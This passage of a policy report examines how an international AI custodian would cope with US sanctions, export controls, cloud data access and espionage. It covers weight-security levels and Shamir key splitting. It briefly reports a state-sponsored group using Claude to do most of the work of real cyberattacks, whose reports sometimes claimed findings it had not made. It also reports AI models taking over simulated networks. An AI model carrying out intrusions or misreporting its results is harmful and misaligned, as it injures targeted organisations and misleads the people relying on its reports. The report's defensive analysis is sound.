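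Those files could include the model weights. OFAC's rules define property broadly enough to cover weights, and they let OFAC sell frozen property and hold the proceeds in a frozen account. Nobody wrote these rules with AI in mind, and the custodian would surely contest a sale. But if an American company stores the weights, a sanction that normally only stops a system could become a way to acquire it. The custodian should use the first days of the licence to copy its weights to machines it owns and then delete the copy on the rented ones.

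The custodian could keep running the machines it owns without anyone's permission. It could use the six months to stock spare parts, though American export controls might stop it from buying new chips. The local power company would have little reason to cut off supply as long as the custodian could pay in francs. An insurer with American business might refuse to renew its policy, leaving the custodian to bear the cost of any damage to a data centre full of expensive machines.

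**Staff.** American engineers, even those living in Geneva, would have to stop working for the custodian by April unless they obtained licences, because their work would count as a service to a blocked body. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government, on free speech grounds, from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates who worked with the ICC. An engineer who repairs servers would have a weaker free speech claim. The order also lets the State Department bar the ICC's foreign employees from the United States. Under the same terms, an Indian engineer at the custodian who hoped to work in California one day might leave too.

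**Users and donors.** The ban covers services that Americans receive from a blocked body as well as those they provide to it, so a biologist in Boston would lose access to the AI once the licence ended. European universities with American grants might forbid their scientists to use it, even if no law required them to. American foundations could no longer donate, which would hurt an institution funded like LawZero. Member governments could pay early, as Japan did, but they would need some confidence that the custodian would survive to use the money.

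On these assumptions, a custodian with its own computers, an account at a central bank and no Americans in essential posts could probably keep running after 7 April, with fewer users and slower repairs. One that rented its machines from an American company might have to shut down that day. A Swiss seat makes much less difference than these choices about suppliers.

### Why a custodian might fare better or worse

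The court's dispute with Washington is about prosecuting citizens of countries that never joined it. A custodian would not prosecute anyone, so the existing order would not cover it, and the President would have to declare a new emergency to sanction it. That would not be difficult, because American courts rarely second-guess such declarations, and a foreign institution that gives rival militaries access to a powerful AI would look more like a security threat than a court does.

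The custodian would also have an AI that the United States might want to use. Washington might hesitate to impose sanctions that cut off American researchers, because they would hurt the United States too. But Trump's order exempts the official business of the US government, including work by its contractors and grant recipients. A similar order could let American agencies keep using the AI while forcing out private users. The custodian might then have to decide whether to keep serving the US government while under its sanctions.

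Being useful also makes a custodian a more attractive target for threats. The court can't change its jurisdiction without a slow treaty amendment, so American pressure to change it may never succeed. A custodian's director, however, could block Chinese accounts or raise the guardrail's threshold α in an afternoon. If the charter required a two-thirds vote and several months' notice for such changes, a threat would be less likely to succeed. The custodian would still need a quick way to fix a real safety problem, so the charter might let the director tighten the guardrail immediately but not loosen it.

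A custodian might try to use a few exemptions in American law. The emergency powers act exempts trade in information such as books and research papers. OFAC has generally limited this exemption to works that already exist, so a published paper would probably qualify but an answer written for one user might not. The act also exempts donations of goods such as food and medicine to relieve suffering, but the President can override the donation exemption, and Trump did so in his order against the court.

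The licence for the court's nine detainees is a more promising model. The United States wants to destroy the court, but it still lets the court pay to keep Duterte and the others detained and healthy. A custodian could ask for a similar licence to pay for guards, security updates and the engineers who maintain the guardrail, because an AI without these would be easier to steal or misuse. It should ask while relations are good and the United States still wants access to the AI. OFAC could later withdraw the licence, but officials would have to justify making a dangerous system less secure.

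Other governments can impose sanctions too, though few have as much reach as the United States. In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Khan and eight ICC judges to prison in their absence, but Russia lacks Washington's power over European banks. China could do more damage to a custodian by restricting exports of equipment or materials than by freezing its money. A custodian that replaced every American supplier with a Chinese one would be exposed to Chinese restrictions instead, and would give Washington a stronger reason to sanction it.

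## Dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and staff

The United States can interfere with a custodian in another country without sanctioning it, because American law applies abroad to chips designed by American companies, to American cloud providers and to American citizens. A custodian in Montréal or near Geneva would almost certainly use such chips and would probably employ some Americans. It might also store files with an American cloud provider.

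### How export law reaches a chip abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes most American export rules. (Its initials, BIS, are also those of the bank in Basel.) Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so many of them never pass through the United States. The bureau reaches them through a "foreign direct product" rule. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate result of using a technology or a piece of software. American export law applies to a foreign-made AI chip if three conditions hold:

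1. The maker used listed American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of American technology.
2. The chip, or the computer that contains it, is on the bureau's list of advanced computing items.
3. The destination or the customer falls within the rule.

The first two conditions cover nearly every leading AI chip, because chipmakers everywhere use American design software and equipment. The third matters less than it did in late 2024, when it limited the rule mainly to certain countries and to companies based in China and other places under an American arms embargo. The rule now covers every destination, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

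Whether a chip subject to American law needs a licence depends on the type of chip, where it is going, who will use it and for what, as BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* explains. The law still applies after the sale, so a custodian near Geneva would need American permission to sell its old machines to a university in Shanghai, even if no American took part in the deal.

### Canada ranked above Switzerland

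In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) describes its three tiers. Eighteen allies were largely exempt, countries under an American arms embargo could not buy the chips, and all other countries were in between. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists Canada among the exempt countries, but not Switzerland.

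Countries in the middle tier had quotas. Switzerland's quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* reports an estimate by CH++, a Swiss science nonprofit, that this would cover about 16,500 of the newest chips, and that the country's 20 largest companies could easily use 60 per cent of them. That would have left about 6,600 for everyone else, including universities, hospitals and any custodian. A much larger allocation was possible only under strict security conditions.

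Guy Parmelin, the Swiss economics minister, said he did not understand the reasons for the ranking. Neutrality doesn't obviously explain it, since Ireland, also neutral, was exempt and Poland, a NATO member, was not.

The rule would also have controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A companion rule would have extended these controls to some weights produced abroad, so a custodian might have needed American permission to move its own model between countries.

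None of this took effect, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. A custodian that had chosen Canada over Switzerland because of the tiers would have lost its reason for doing so within four months. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The bureau formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, only in November 2026.

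### What applies in late 2026

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips to enter about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Neither Canada nor Switzerland is one of them, so the two countries are now equal on this point.

The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore to the list because of the risk that chips sent there would end up in China. Hausenloy and colleagues had given Singapore as an example of a neutral site for their international AI facility. An American company can still send chips to its own data centre there if the supplier reports the shipments each month, but an international custodian would need a licence. The commerce secretary may add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

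Another part of the rule applies in every country and matters more to a custodian that wants to serve Chinese users. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Swissinfo's figures imply that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A custodian with 10,000 H100s would cross it if Chinese companies used about 8 per cent of its capacity.

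Answering questions rather than renting out machines might not exempt a custodian. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau also counts computing that a data centre provides to a customer from elsewhere who then supplies models to a Chinese company. It is less clear whether a Chinese university counts as a company, or how anyone would measure the computing behind a single answer.

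The bureau relies on suppliers to enforce the control. Before selling chips to a foreign data centre, a supplier must find out how the centre checks its customers and whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't say, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. A custodian with CERN's immunities could therefore have to describe its users to a chip supplier, even though it could refuse to show its user records to the Swiss police.

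US export controls can also restrict the use of chips that are already installed. Suppose a custodian buys machines in 2027 for European scientists and lets Chinese companies use them two years later. The bureau treats that change of use as a new transfer, which needs a licence if it exceeds the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule applies to whoever has the hardware, including a foreign operator that had no part in importing it. Data centres that already give such companies significant computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". American officials can therefore stop a data centre in Geneva from getting more chips, even though they can't enter its server room.

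The bureau may have exceeded its powers. Its guidance had left cloud computing outside its rules, and it had supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore doubts that the bureau has authority for every part of the rule. A custodian could hardly rely on that doubt when building a data centre, because its suppliers would obey the rule until a court struck it down. The custodian could also apply for licences, which the bureau will consider case by case, but it would then need the US government's permission to serve some of its users.

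### Records in an American company's hands

Chip rules affect what a custodian can buy. The CLOUD Act of 2018 can also give American investigators access to data it stores with outside providers. The Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Investigators got a warrant for the emails in 2013, but a federal appeals court held in 2016 that the warrant did not cover data stored in Ireland. Congress passed the Act before the Supreme Court ruled on the case. A provider must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored.

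The act covers companies under the jurisdiction of American courts that offer communications, storage or computing to the public. That includes American companies' data centres in Zurich and Montréal, and can include foreign companies that do enough business in the United States. LawZero's plan to use Canadian computing firms therefore reduces its exposure, but might not remove it if those firms also operate in the United States.

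American investigators normally need a warrant to get the content of files, based on probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. They can get account names, billing records and connection logs more easily. If a custodian kept its query records with an American provider, a warrant could cover the questions asked by a scientist suspected of designing a weapon. The weights would be harder to demand, unless someone were accused of stealing or illegally exporting them. Section 702, the surveillance power that Congress widened in 2024, requires no suspicion of a crime.

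A provider can object that handing over the data would break another country's law. The act provides a procedure for this objection only if the other country has an agreement with the United States, and by mid-2025 only Britain and Australia had one in force. For data in Switzerland or Canada, the provider would have to rely on American courts' general respect for foreign law, which leaves the judge a lot of discretion. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French public data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened.

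### What the custodian's own keys prevent

A custodian can encrypt its files before uploading them and keep the keys on its own machines. A provider that receives a warrant can then hand over only encrypted data, and the CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt the data they hold. This works well for backups and old query records, but it does not hide who holds the account or when large amounts of data move, or stop the provider from closing the account.

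Encryption protects a running model much less than a stored backup. A chip can't compute with encrypted weights at any useful speed, so the machine must decrypt them first, and whoever controls the machine may be able to copy them. Some newer processors reduce this risk by encrypting their working memory and proving to the customer which software is running. The customer must still trust the chip's maker, which is usually American. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract keys from protected memory on Intel and AMD machines. A cloud provider always has such access. A custodian could therefore reasonably keep encrypted backups with an American company, but it should run the model on its own computers.

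The custodian would also need to check which American AI services its engineers use. After Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to look for internal tools and automated systems that sent requests to those models. A custodian in Geneva that used Fable to maintain its software would have suddenly lost access to it, though Anthropic's other models remained available.

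### Engineers and their passports

Some American export controls apply to people and, like American sanctions, bind citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. These "US persons" need a licence to support certain activities abroad, even if they use no American goods. The activities include work on weapons of mass destruction and work for military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and some other countries.

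In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, promptly told its American employees to stop serving customers there, because they had to obey American law even though they worked for a Dutch company.

An American engineer who kept a custodian's servers running for European biologists would break none of these rules, but would break them if a Chinese military intelligence agency became a user. The bureau can also send individual US persons "is informed" letters, like the one Anthropic received. Immunity from Swiss courts would not protect the engineer from prosecution in the United States, and many engineers would resign rather than take that risk.

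Showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it to that person's country. If a custodian received confidential chip designs or software from an American supplier, it might need a licence before showing them to its Chinese or Iranian engineers.

China has written similar rules. In October 2025 it announced that Chinese citizens would need permission to help with rare-earth mining and processing abroad, and that some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese licence. It suspended these measures the next month in a trade truce with the United States.

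The best protection is to ensure that no essential task depends on staff of one nationality. If the only three people who can restart the system are American, the US government could block a restart with a single letter. Training two Americans, two Indians and two Swiss for the job would leave four people able to do it after such a letter.

### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

The foundation that maintained the RISC-V chip standard moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in March 2020, becoming a Swiss association, partly because of fears about American trade rules. RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began it in 2010, and it is open, so anyone may design chips with it without paying for a licence. American restrictions had not interfered with the foundation's work,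 but its chief executive, Calista Redmond, said in 2019 that members around the world would be more comfortable if it were based outside the United States.

The US government continued to scrutinize RISC-V after the move. In October 2023 Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Americans should need an export licence before working with Chinese organizations on it. The next month 18 members of Congress from both parties asked the Biden administration what it would do to stop China from dominating RISC-V. The Commerce Department said in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but did not impose a licence requirement at the time.

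The new seat means that American authorities can no longer dissolve the association or rewrite its charter, and its Chinese members have stayed. But McCaul's proposal concerned American engineers and companies, and Congress can regulate them as easily as before. Publishing its standard protects the association better, because American export rules generally do not cover published information. A custodian that kept its weights secret would not have this protection and would have to rely on its seat alone.

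RISC-V also doesn't solve the chip supply problem. A custodian could commission its own AI chip based on the open standard, but the factory would still use American software and equipment, so the direct product rule would apply. The November rule also requires factories to get a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized" under the bureau's rules.

### Owning the machines

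Even a custodian that owns its computers depends on manufacturers for repairs and software updates. Buying from several of them protects it against a shortage or a bankruptcy, but much less against action by the US government, because the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the leading AI chips. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance in May 2025 about the risks of using certain Huawei AI chips, so a custodian that bought them might frighten its American suppliers.

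Spare chips would help for a few years. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from their memory. If each had ruined a chip, which is surely too pessimistic, about 9 per cent would fail each year. At that rate, a custodian that started with 10,000 chips and could buy no more would have about 6,200 after five years. Storing a few thousand spares would keep it at full strength, but they would cost tens of millions of dollars or more and might never be used.

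Chips also fall behind newer models while they still work. Going by Swissinfo's figures, the newest chips in early 2025 had about three times the processing performance of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. At that pace, a custodian cut off from new chips would be using hardware a third as powerful as the best after about three years, and a ninth as powerful after six. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which opened in 2024 with 10,752 chips, might get its next upgrade between 2028 and 2032, so a public research centre can evidently keep working with older chips for several years.

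If a ban cut off sales of new chips, the existing model would still answer questions as fast as before, but the custodian could no longer train a successor at a reasonable cost while laboratories elsewhere moved ahead. It could reduce this risk by replacing a third of its machines every two years, so that it would always have some newer ones if a ban began. But each purchase would also give the US government a new chance to attach conditions.

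## Espionage: what the host can prevent and what it may do itself

A custodian that owns its computers is harder to switch off, but not necessarily harder to steal from, because thieves need no licence or court order. The host country's intelligence service is usually the organization best able to stop them, but it is also the one best placed to steal from the custodian itself.

### What a spy would want

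The weights are the main target because stealing them avoids the expense of training, as RAND, an American research organization, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost US$78 million to train. A thief with the finished weights would need only the model's general design, which is easier to steal, and enough computers to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words. One copy is enough, because the thief can duplicate it and the custodian can't recall it.

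Query records lose their value faster. A vaccine laboratory's queries from last year show what it was working on then, so a spy who wants current information must keep access to the system or break in again, and each intrusion gives the custodian another chance to notice.

The answers also need protection, since a rival can train a copycat model on enough of them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) extends protection to the data that go into a model, because an intruder could tamper with them. Someone who gained access to Scientist AI's training texts, for example, could relabel a false claim as an established fact. The Predictor would then give everyone the wrong probability, even though nothing had been stolen.

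Data-centre security cannot protect everything staff know. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the methods for improving an AI.

### Five levels of security

RAND's 2024 study interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

1. **SL1:** amateurs.
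2. **SL2:** professional hackers who are looking for easy targets.
3. **SL3:** criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
4. **SL4:** routine operations by leading intelligence services, which can each run more than 100 a year.
5. **SL5:** the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

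From SL4 upwards, hardware limits how fast data can leave. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours. If the hardware let out only one megabit a second, the theft would take about 185 days, but the custodian could still send about twenty answers of a thousand words each every second. The limit wouldn't protect the query records, because a million questions of a hundred words each could leave in 80 minutes. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits cheap and very effective, while others considered them useless and disruptive.

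In 2024 RAND wrote that no one could yet achieve SL5. A study described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* also found that neither AI laboratories nor existing data centres could stop a capable state from stealing weights. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to US$1 billion. It would require laboratories to keep each set of weights in one building, on a network with no outside connection, and to let nobody into the secure area alone.

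By August 2026 RAND was more optimistic. According to its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proven technology is enough to build an SL5 centre that only runs trained models. Such a centre would suit a custodian, whose main job is to run a finished system. It would use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. But its connections would be limited and its software fixed, so RAND recommends these centres for national security and emergency response, not for general use. RAND also calls for prototypes, which means the design is still unproven, and a custodian that answered thousands of scientists a day would be a difficult first test of it.

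### Attacks run by AI

The levels assume that a serious attack takes many skilled people, and AI is making this less true. The British government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o (2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. In April 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos Preview a larger budget, and it completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

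The simulated network had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The tests therefore don't show that an AI could get through a well-guarded network, though stronger models have appeared since. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in real attacks on about thirty organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude's reports sometimes included things it had not found.

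For a custodian, the number of attacks may matter more than their quality. If each attack had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred attacks would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. AI could let a second-rank intelligence service make as many attempts as a leading one does now. The custodian could use its own AI to find and repair flaws first, which would depend more on its engineers than on its host. AI is much less able to replace a bribed technician or an agent on the staff, and the host's help against these is harder to replace.

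### Why the best protection comes from a spy agency

RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes the same point about companies at the upper end of SL4. An agency that breaks into foreign networks knows methods that the public may not learn about for years. It may intercept plans for an attack before the attack begins. It can check a job applicant against secret files, and its government can expel a foreign spy.

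Private employers can do only part of this. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff vetting, which they call the best imitation of government clearance a private body can manage, but they leave open whether it would be good enough.

Every form of security help the host provides also gives it a way to spy on the custodian. An agency that vets engineers can approve one of its own agents. If it monitors the custodian's network for intruders, it can also monitor the users, and if it certifies encryption equipment, it can approve equipment with weak encryption. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, but RAND warns that organizations will find their weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. One of the 38 attack methods it lists is a military takeover, which encryption and vetting cannot prevent.

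Much of the expertise is also American. The draft SL5 standard takes its building rules from US intelligence agencies and one of its encryption rules from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. NIST, the US standards agency, published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, in July 2026. A custodian in Geneva could copy these documents, but it might not receive secret warnings. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to protect "America's strategic AI assets", which would not obviously include a foreign custodian.

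### What happened to hosted institutions

Several international bodies in the candidate countries or in the Netherlands have already been targets.

| Target | Date | Suspected attacker | Method | Known loss | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), Montréal | November 2016 | A group with ties to China | Break-in to servers, then attempts to infect visitors to its website | Unclear | An analyst at an American defence company |
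| Chemical-weapons organization (OPCW), The Hague | April 2018 | Russian military intelligence | Equipment close to the building | None; stopped in time | Dutch military intelligence, with British help |
| ICRC, Geneva | November 2021 | Unknown | A software flaw that the ICRC had not yet repaired | Data on over 515,000 people | A security company the ICRC had hired |
| International Criminal Court, The Hague | April 2022 | Russian military intelligence | An officer posing as an intern | None; refused entry | Dutch civilian intelligence |
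| International Criminal Court | September 2023 | Not confirmed | A targeted attack for espionage | Not made public | The court's own monitoring |
| International Criminal Court | June 2025 | Not made public | A "sophisticated and targeted" attack | Not made public | The court's own monitoring |

The Dutch services did best against people who had to come in person. ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018) describes how four Russian officers set up equipment near the OPCW and were preparing to hack its networks. The Netherlands expelled them. According to the UK Government's *Minister for Europe statement*, the OPCW was at the time checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent used in Salisbury against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. It was also about to investigate a chemical attack in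 Syria. A hacker could have learned how either inquiry was going before the OPCW's member states did.

The intern had a Brazilian identity and a place at the court. The AIVD, the Dutch civilian intelligence service, says it informed the court and reported him to the immigration authorities, who put him on the first flight back to Brazil (AIVD, 2022). The court later called the attempt "almost successful". A custodian that recruited from thirty countries would receive many applications it could not check, and without a service like the AIVD it might hire someone like him.

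By contrast, the ICRC and the court, or a company they had hired, were the first to find the break-ins on their networks. After the 2023 attack, the court worked with the Netherlands and outside experts to limit the damage, and Dutch police opened a criminal investigation (ICC (2023)). The court credited its own alert systems with detecting the 2025 attack (ICC (2025)). It gave no motive and did not say whether the attackers had reached sensitive case information, according to The Record's *International Criminal Court targeted by new ‘sophisticated’ attack*. JURIST's *Netherlands dispatch* (2025) notes that The Hague was hosting a NATO summit at the time and that pro-Russian activists were disrupting Dutch websites, but this is not evidence of who attacked the court. Intelligence services keep many of their successes secret, so the public cases may understate what the Dutch did to protect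 the court's networks.

The ICRC (2022) reports that the attackers wrote code specifically for its servers and could pass as legitimate administrators, so encrypting the data did not stop them. They went unnoticed for about 70 days. At one megabit a second, a thief could copy only about 38 per cent of a two-terabyte model in that time, but could copy every query record many times over. The ICRC also offered to talk confidentially with the attackers, as it usually does. It could still ask them not to publish the stolen names, but a government that has copied an AI has little reason to stop using it.

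Spies also follow an institution's staff to other countries. According to an American indictment, Russian officers hacked a Canadian anti-doping official's laptop at a Lausanne hotel in 2016, then used it to get into his organization's network in Canada. Private companies may also target staff and their families, whom office security does little to protect. NL Times' *Dutch probe finds two London intelligence firms spied on ICC staffers, relatives* (2026) reports that the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator investigated a secret operation by two such companies.

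### Crypto AG and what the Swiss knew

For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, many of which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. They rigged many of the machines so that they could read messages that looked secure. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA kept its share until 2018. Journalists from the Washington Post and from German and Swiss television revealed this in February 2020.

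An earlier sign came in 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. He seems not to have known about the rigging. After his release he raised his suspicions publicly, and the Swiss federal police investigated but found no proof.

A Swiss parliamentary oversight committee concluded in November 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that the company belonged to foreign agencies and exported machines with weak encryption. The service later obtained the information it needed to read messages from those machines. The committee found this cooperation with the Americans lawful but criticized the service for leaving defence ministers uninformed for years.

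The Swiss service had a reason to stay silent, since it would have lost a source by warning Crypto AG's customers. A custodian's host could face the same choice. If its agents discovered that the CIA had access to the query records, they could warn the custodian or ask the CIA for a share of what it was reading. The Dutch warned the court about the Russian intern in 2022, but they had nothing to gain by staying silent.

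In Switzerland's favour, Parliament investigated the affair and published its findings within nine months. But by then the service had known the truth for 27 years, and others had already read customers' messages.

### How the four hosts compare

**Canada.** Canada belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Its signals agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), has several thousand employees and receives warnings from its larger partners. Canadian law allows CSE to defend a private institution's network if the defence minister has designated the network as important and its owner asks for help in writing. For a custodian that most feared China or Russia, this would be among the best protection available outside the United States.

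The alliance would also bring the NSA closer to the custodian. CSE may not aim its foreign intelligence work at Canadians or at anyone in Canada, but that rule does not protect a biologist in Delhi who sends the AI a question. By custom, the five countries mostly do not spy on one another's governments. No court enforces this custom, and it probably would not cover an international body in Montréal. In 2013 the broadcaster CBC published a leaked American document showing that the NSA had planned surveillance from the US embassy in Ottawa during the 2010 G20 summit in Toronto, in close coordination with its Canadian partner. The document did not name the targets.

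The alliance did not prevent the 2016 break-in at ICAO. CBC reported in 2019 that the first warning came from an analyst at Lockheed Martin and that ICAO's staff then responded badly.

**Switzerland.** The Federal Intelligence Service has only a few hundred employees and many foreign spies to watch. In 2023 it estimated that at least a third of the roughly 220 staff at Russian missions in Switzerland worked for Russian intelligence. The service relies on partners for much of its intelligence. It helped the Dutch and the British stop the officers caught near the OPCW, who had planned to travel on to the Swiss laboratory at Spiez. The laboratory was analysing samples from the Salisbury attack. Because the service depends on its partners, it may hesitate to warn a custodian that one of them is spying on it.

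Switzerland is outside the Five Eyes, but it runs its own interception system. Swiss law lets its intelligence service search communications that cross the border by cable, which would include nearly every question from a foreign scientist. A Swiss court ruled in late 2025 that this system did not adequately protect basic rights, but let it continue for up to five years while Parliament fixes the law. The custodian's users could hide the content of their questions by encrypting them in transit, but the service could still see that they were sending questions.

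A treaty organization has no intelligence service and no power to expel anyone, so it depends on its host country for both. The OPCW (2018) described the Netherlands as responsible for protecting its headquarters. Its statement says that Dutch officials briefed its director-general on 4 October 2018, the day the Netherlands made the operation against the OPCW public and almost six months after stopping it. They may have told him privately before then, but they could choose when to tell him.

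Member states could lend the organization experts and pass on warnings, but they would be reluctant to share their best intelligence with an office that employed citizens of rival countries. The organization's immunities would stop the host's police from entering uninvited to search for microphones, and would also let it hide its failures. In 2019 hackers got into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna. The UN did not tell most of the staff affected, and no data protection regulator could make it tell them.

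**A great power.** The United States probably has the strongest defensive agencies in the world, and a custodian in Virginia might receive secret briefings that one in Geneva would struggle to get. But in 2013 Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken the encryption of the UN's internal video conferences in New York. The headquarters agreement, which kept American officials out of the building, did not prevent this. China's services have broad legal powers at home and face even less outside scrutiny than American agencies. Both governments can also openly order the custodian to hand over the same records, but spying lets them avoid a dispute over the order.

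A custodian that chose its host purely for skill at catching foreign spies would pick the United States and probably rank Canada second. If it worried most about American spying, it would prefer Switzerland. Switzerland's advantage is modest, because the NSA can spy in a country without its government's permission.

### Accepting help without opening the door

A custodian can sort a host's offers of protection by how much access they require the host to have. Warnings, guards outside the fence and the expulsion of foreign intelligence officers require almost none, so the custodian can accept these from any host. Sensors inside its network require a great deal, but the custodian could instead buy its own monitoring, as the ICRC did, and show the host's experts only the evidence of a particular attack.

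Equipment can come from more than one country. The NSA's "Rule of Two", which Thiergart and colleagues adopt, calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on the links between sites. An international custodian could choose suppliers in rival countries, say one American and one Chinese. A government that had rigged one device, as the owners of Crypto AG did, would then still have to break the other. Vetting could also be shared, with the host checking an applicant's background and a second member state keeping the right to object. Splitting the keys to the weights would limit the damage if both states missed a spy.

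The host-state agreement should also forbid the host to intercept the custodian's communications or help an ally to do so, and require it to report any intrusion within a few days of discovering it. The custodian could not check that the host was keeping these promises, but if someone leaked evidence of a breach, the custodian's member states could take the host to court. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia, a Five Eyes member, to stop interfering with East Timor's communications with its lawyers, after Australian agents had seized documents from one of them. Australia later returned the papers. If the host copied the AI's weights, the harm would be harder to undo, because no court could confirm that the host had handed over or destroyed every copy.

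## Splitting custody among several countries, or moving the seat

A custodian that fears its own host can use threshold custody to make sure that no single country can unlock the weights. The key is split into n shares so that any k of them, but no fewer, unlock the weights, and no country holds k of them. Having sites in several countries does not give this protection by itself. CERN's site lies in two countries, and the World Anti-Doping Agency has its seat in one country and its offices in another, but neither arrangement requires two governments to agree before someone can open a safe.

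### How to split a key

The weights themselves stay in one piece. If a custodian wanted five share-holders, any three of whom could open the file, it would proceed as follows:

1. A machine with no network connection encrypts the weights with a random key, a number far too long to guess. The encrypted file is useless without the key, so the custodian can keep copies of it in several countries.
2. The machine turns the key into five shares and erases the key.
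3. Couriers take one share to each holder.
4. When the custodian needs the weights, three holders bring their shares to a secure machine, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the file.
5. The machine erases the key again, and the holders take their shares home.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. It hides the key at the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Suppose the key is 7 and the machine draws the curve

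f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²,

having picked the other two numbers, 2 and 1, at random. The five shares are the heights of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, so three holders can work out where it crosses the axis. For the first three shares, the sum is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two holders can draw such a curve through their points for any key they care to name, so they can't tell which key is right. (Real systems use enormous whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, because ordinary arithmetic would give away hints.)

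The fourth step is the weakest, because whoever controls the machine that rebuilds the key can keep a copy. The holders should therefore bring their own experts to inspect the machine. Changing the key later would protect only new copies of the file, since the old key would still open any old copy a thief had kept.

### The internet's root key

A similar system already protects the internet's Domain Name System, which looks up the number that matches a web address. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has tampered with the reply, and these signatures all depend on a root key. IANA, the part of the California nonprofit ICANN that manages the top of the system, uses this key at formal ceremonies, normally four times a year.

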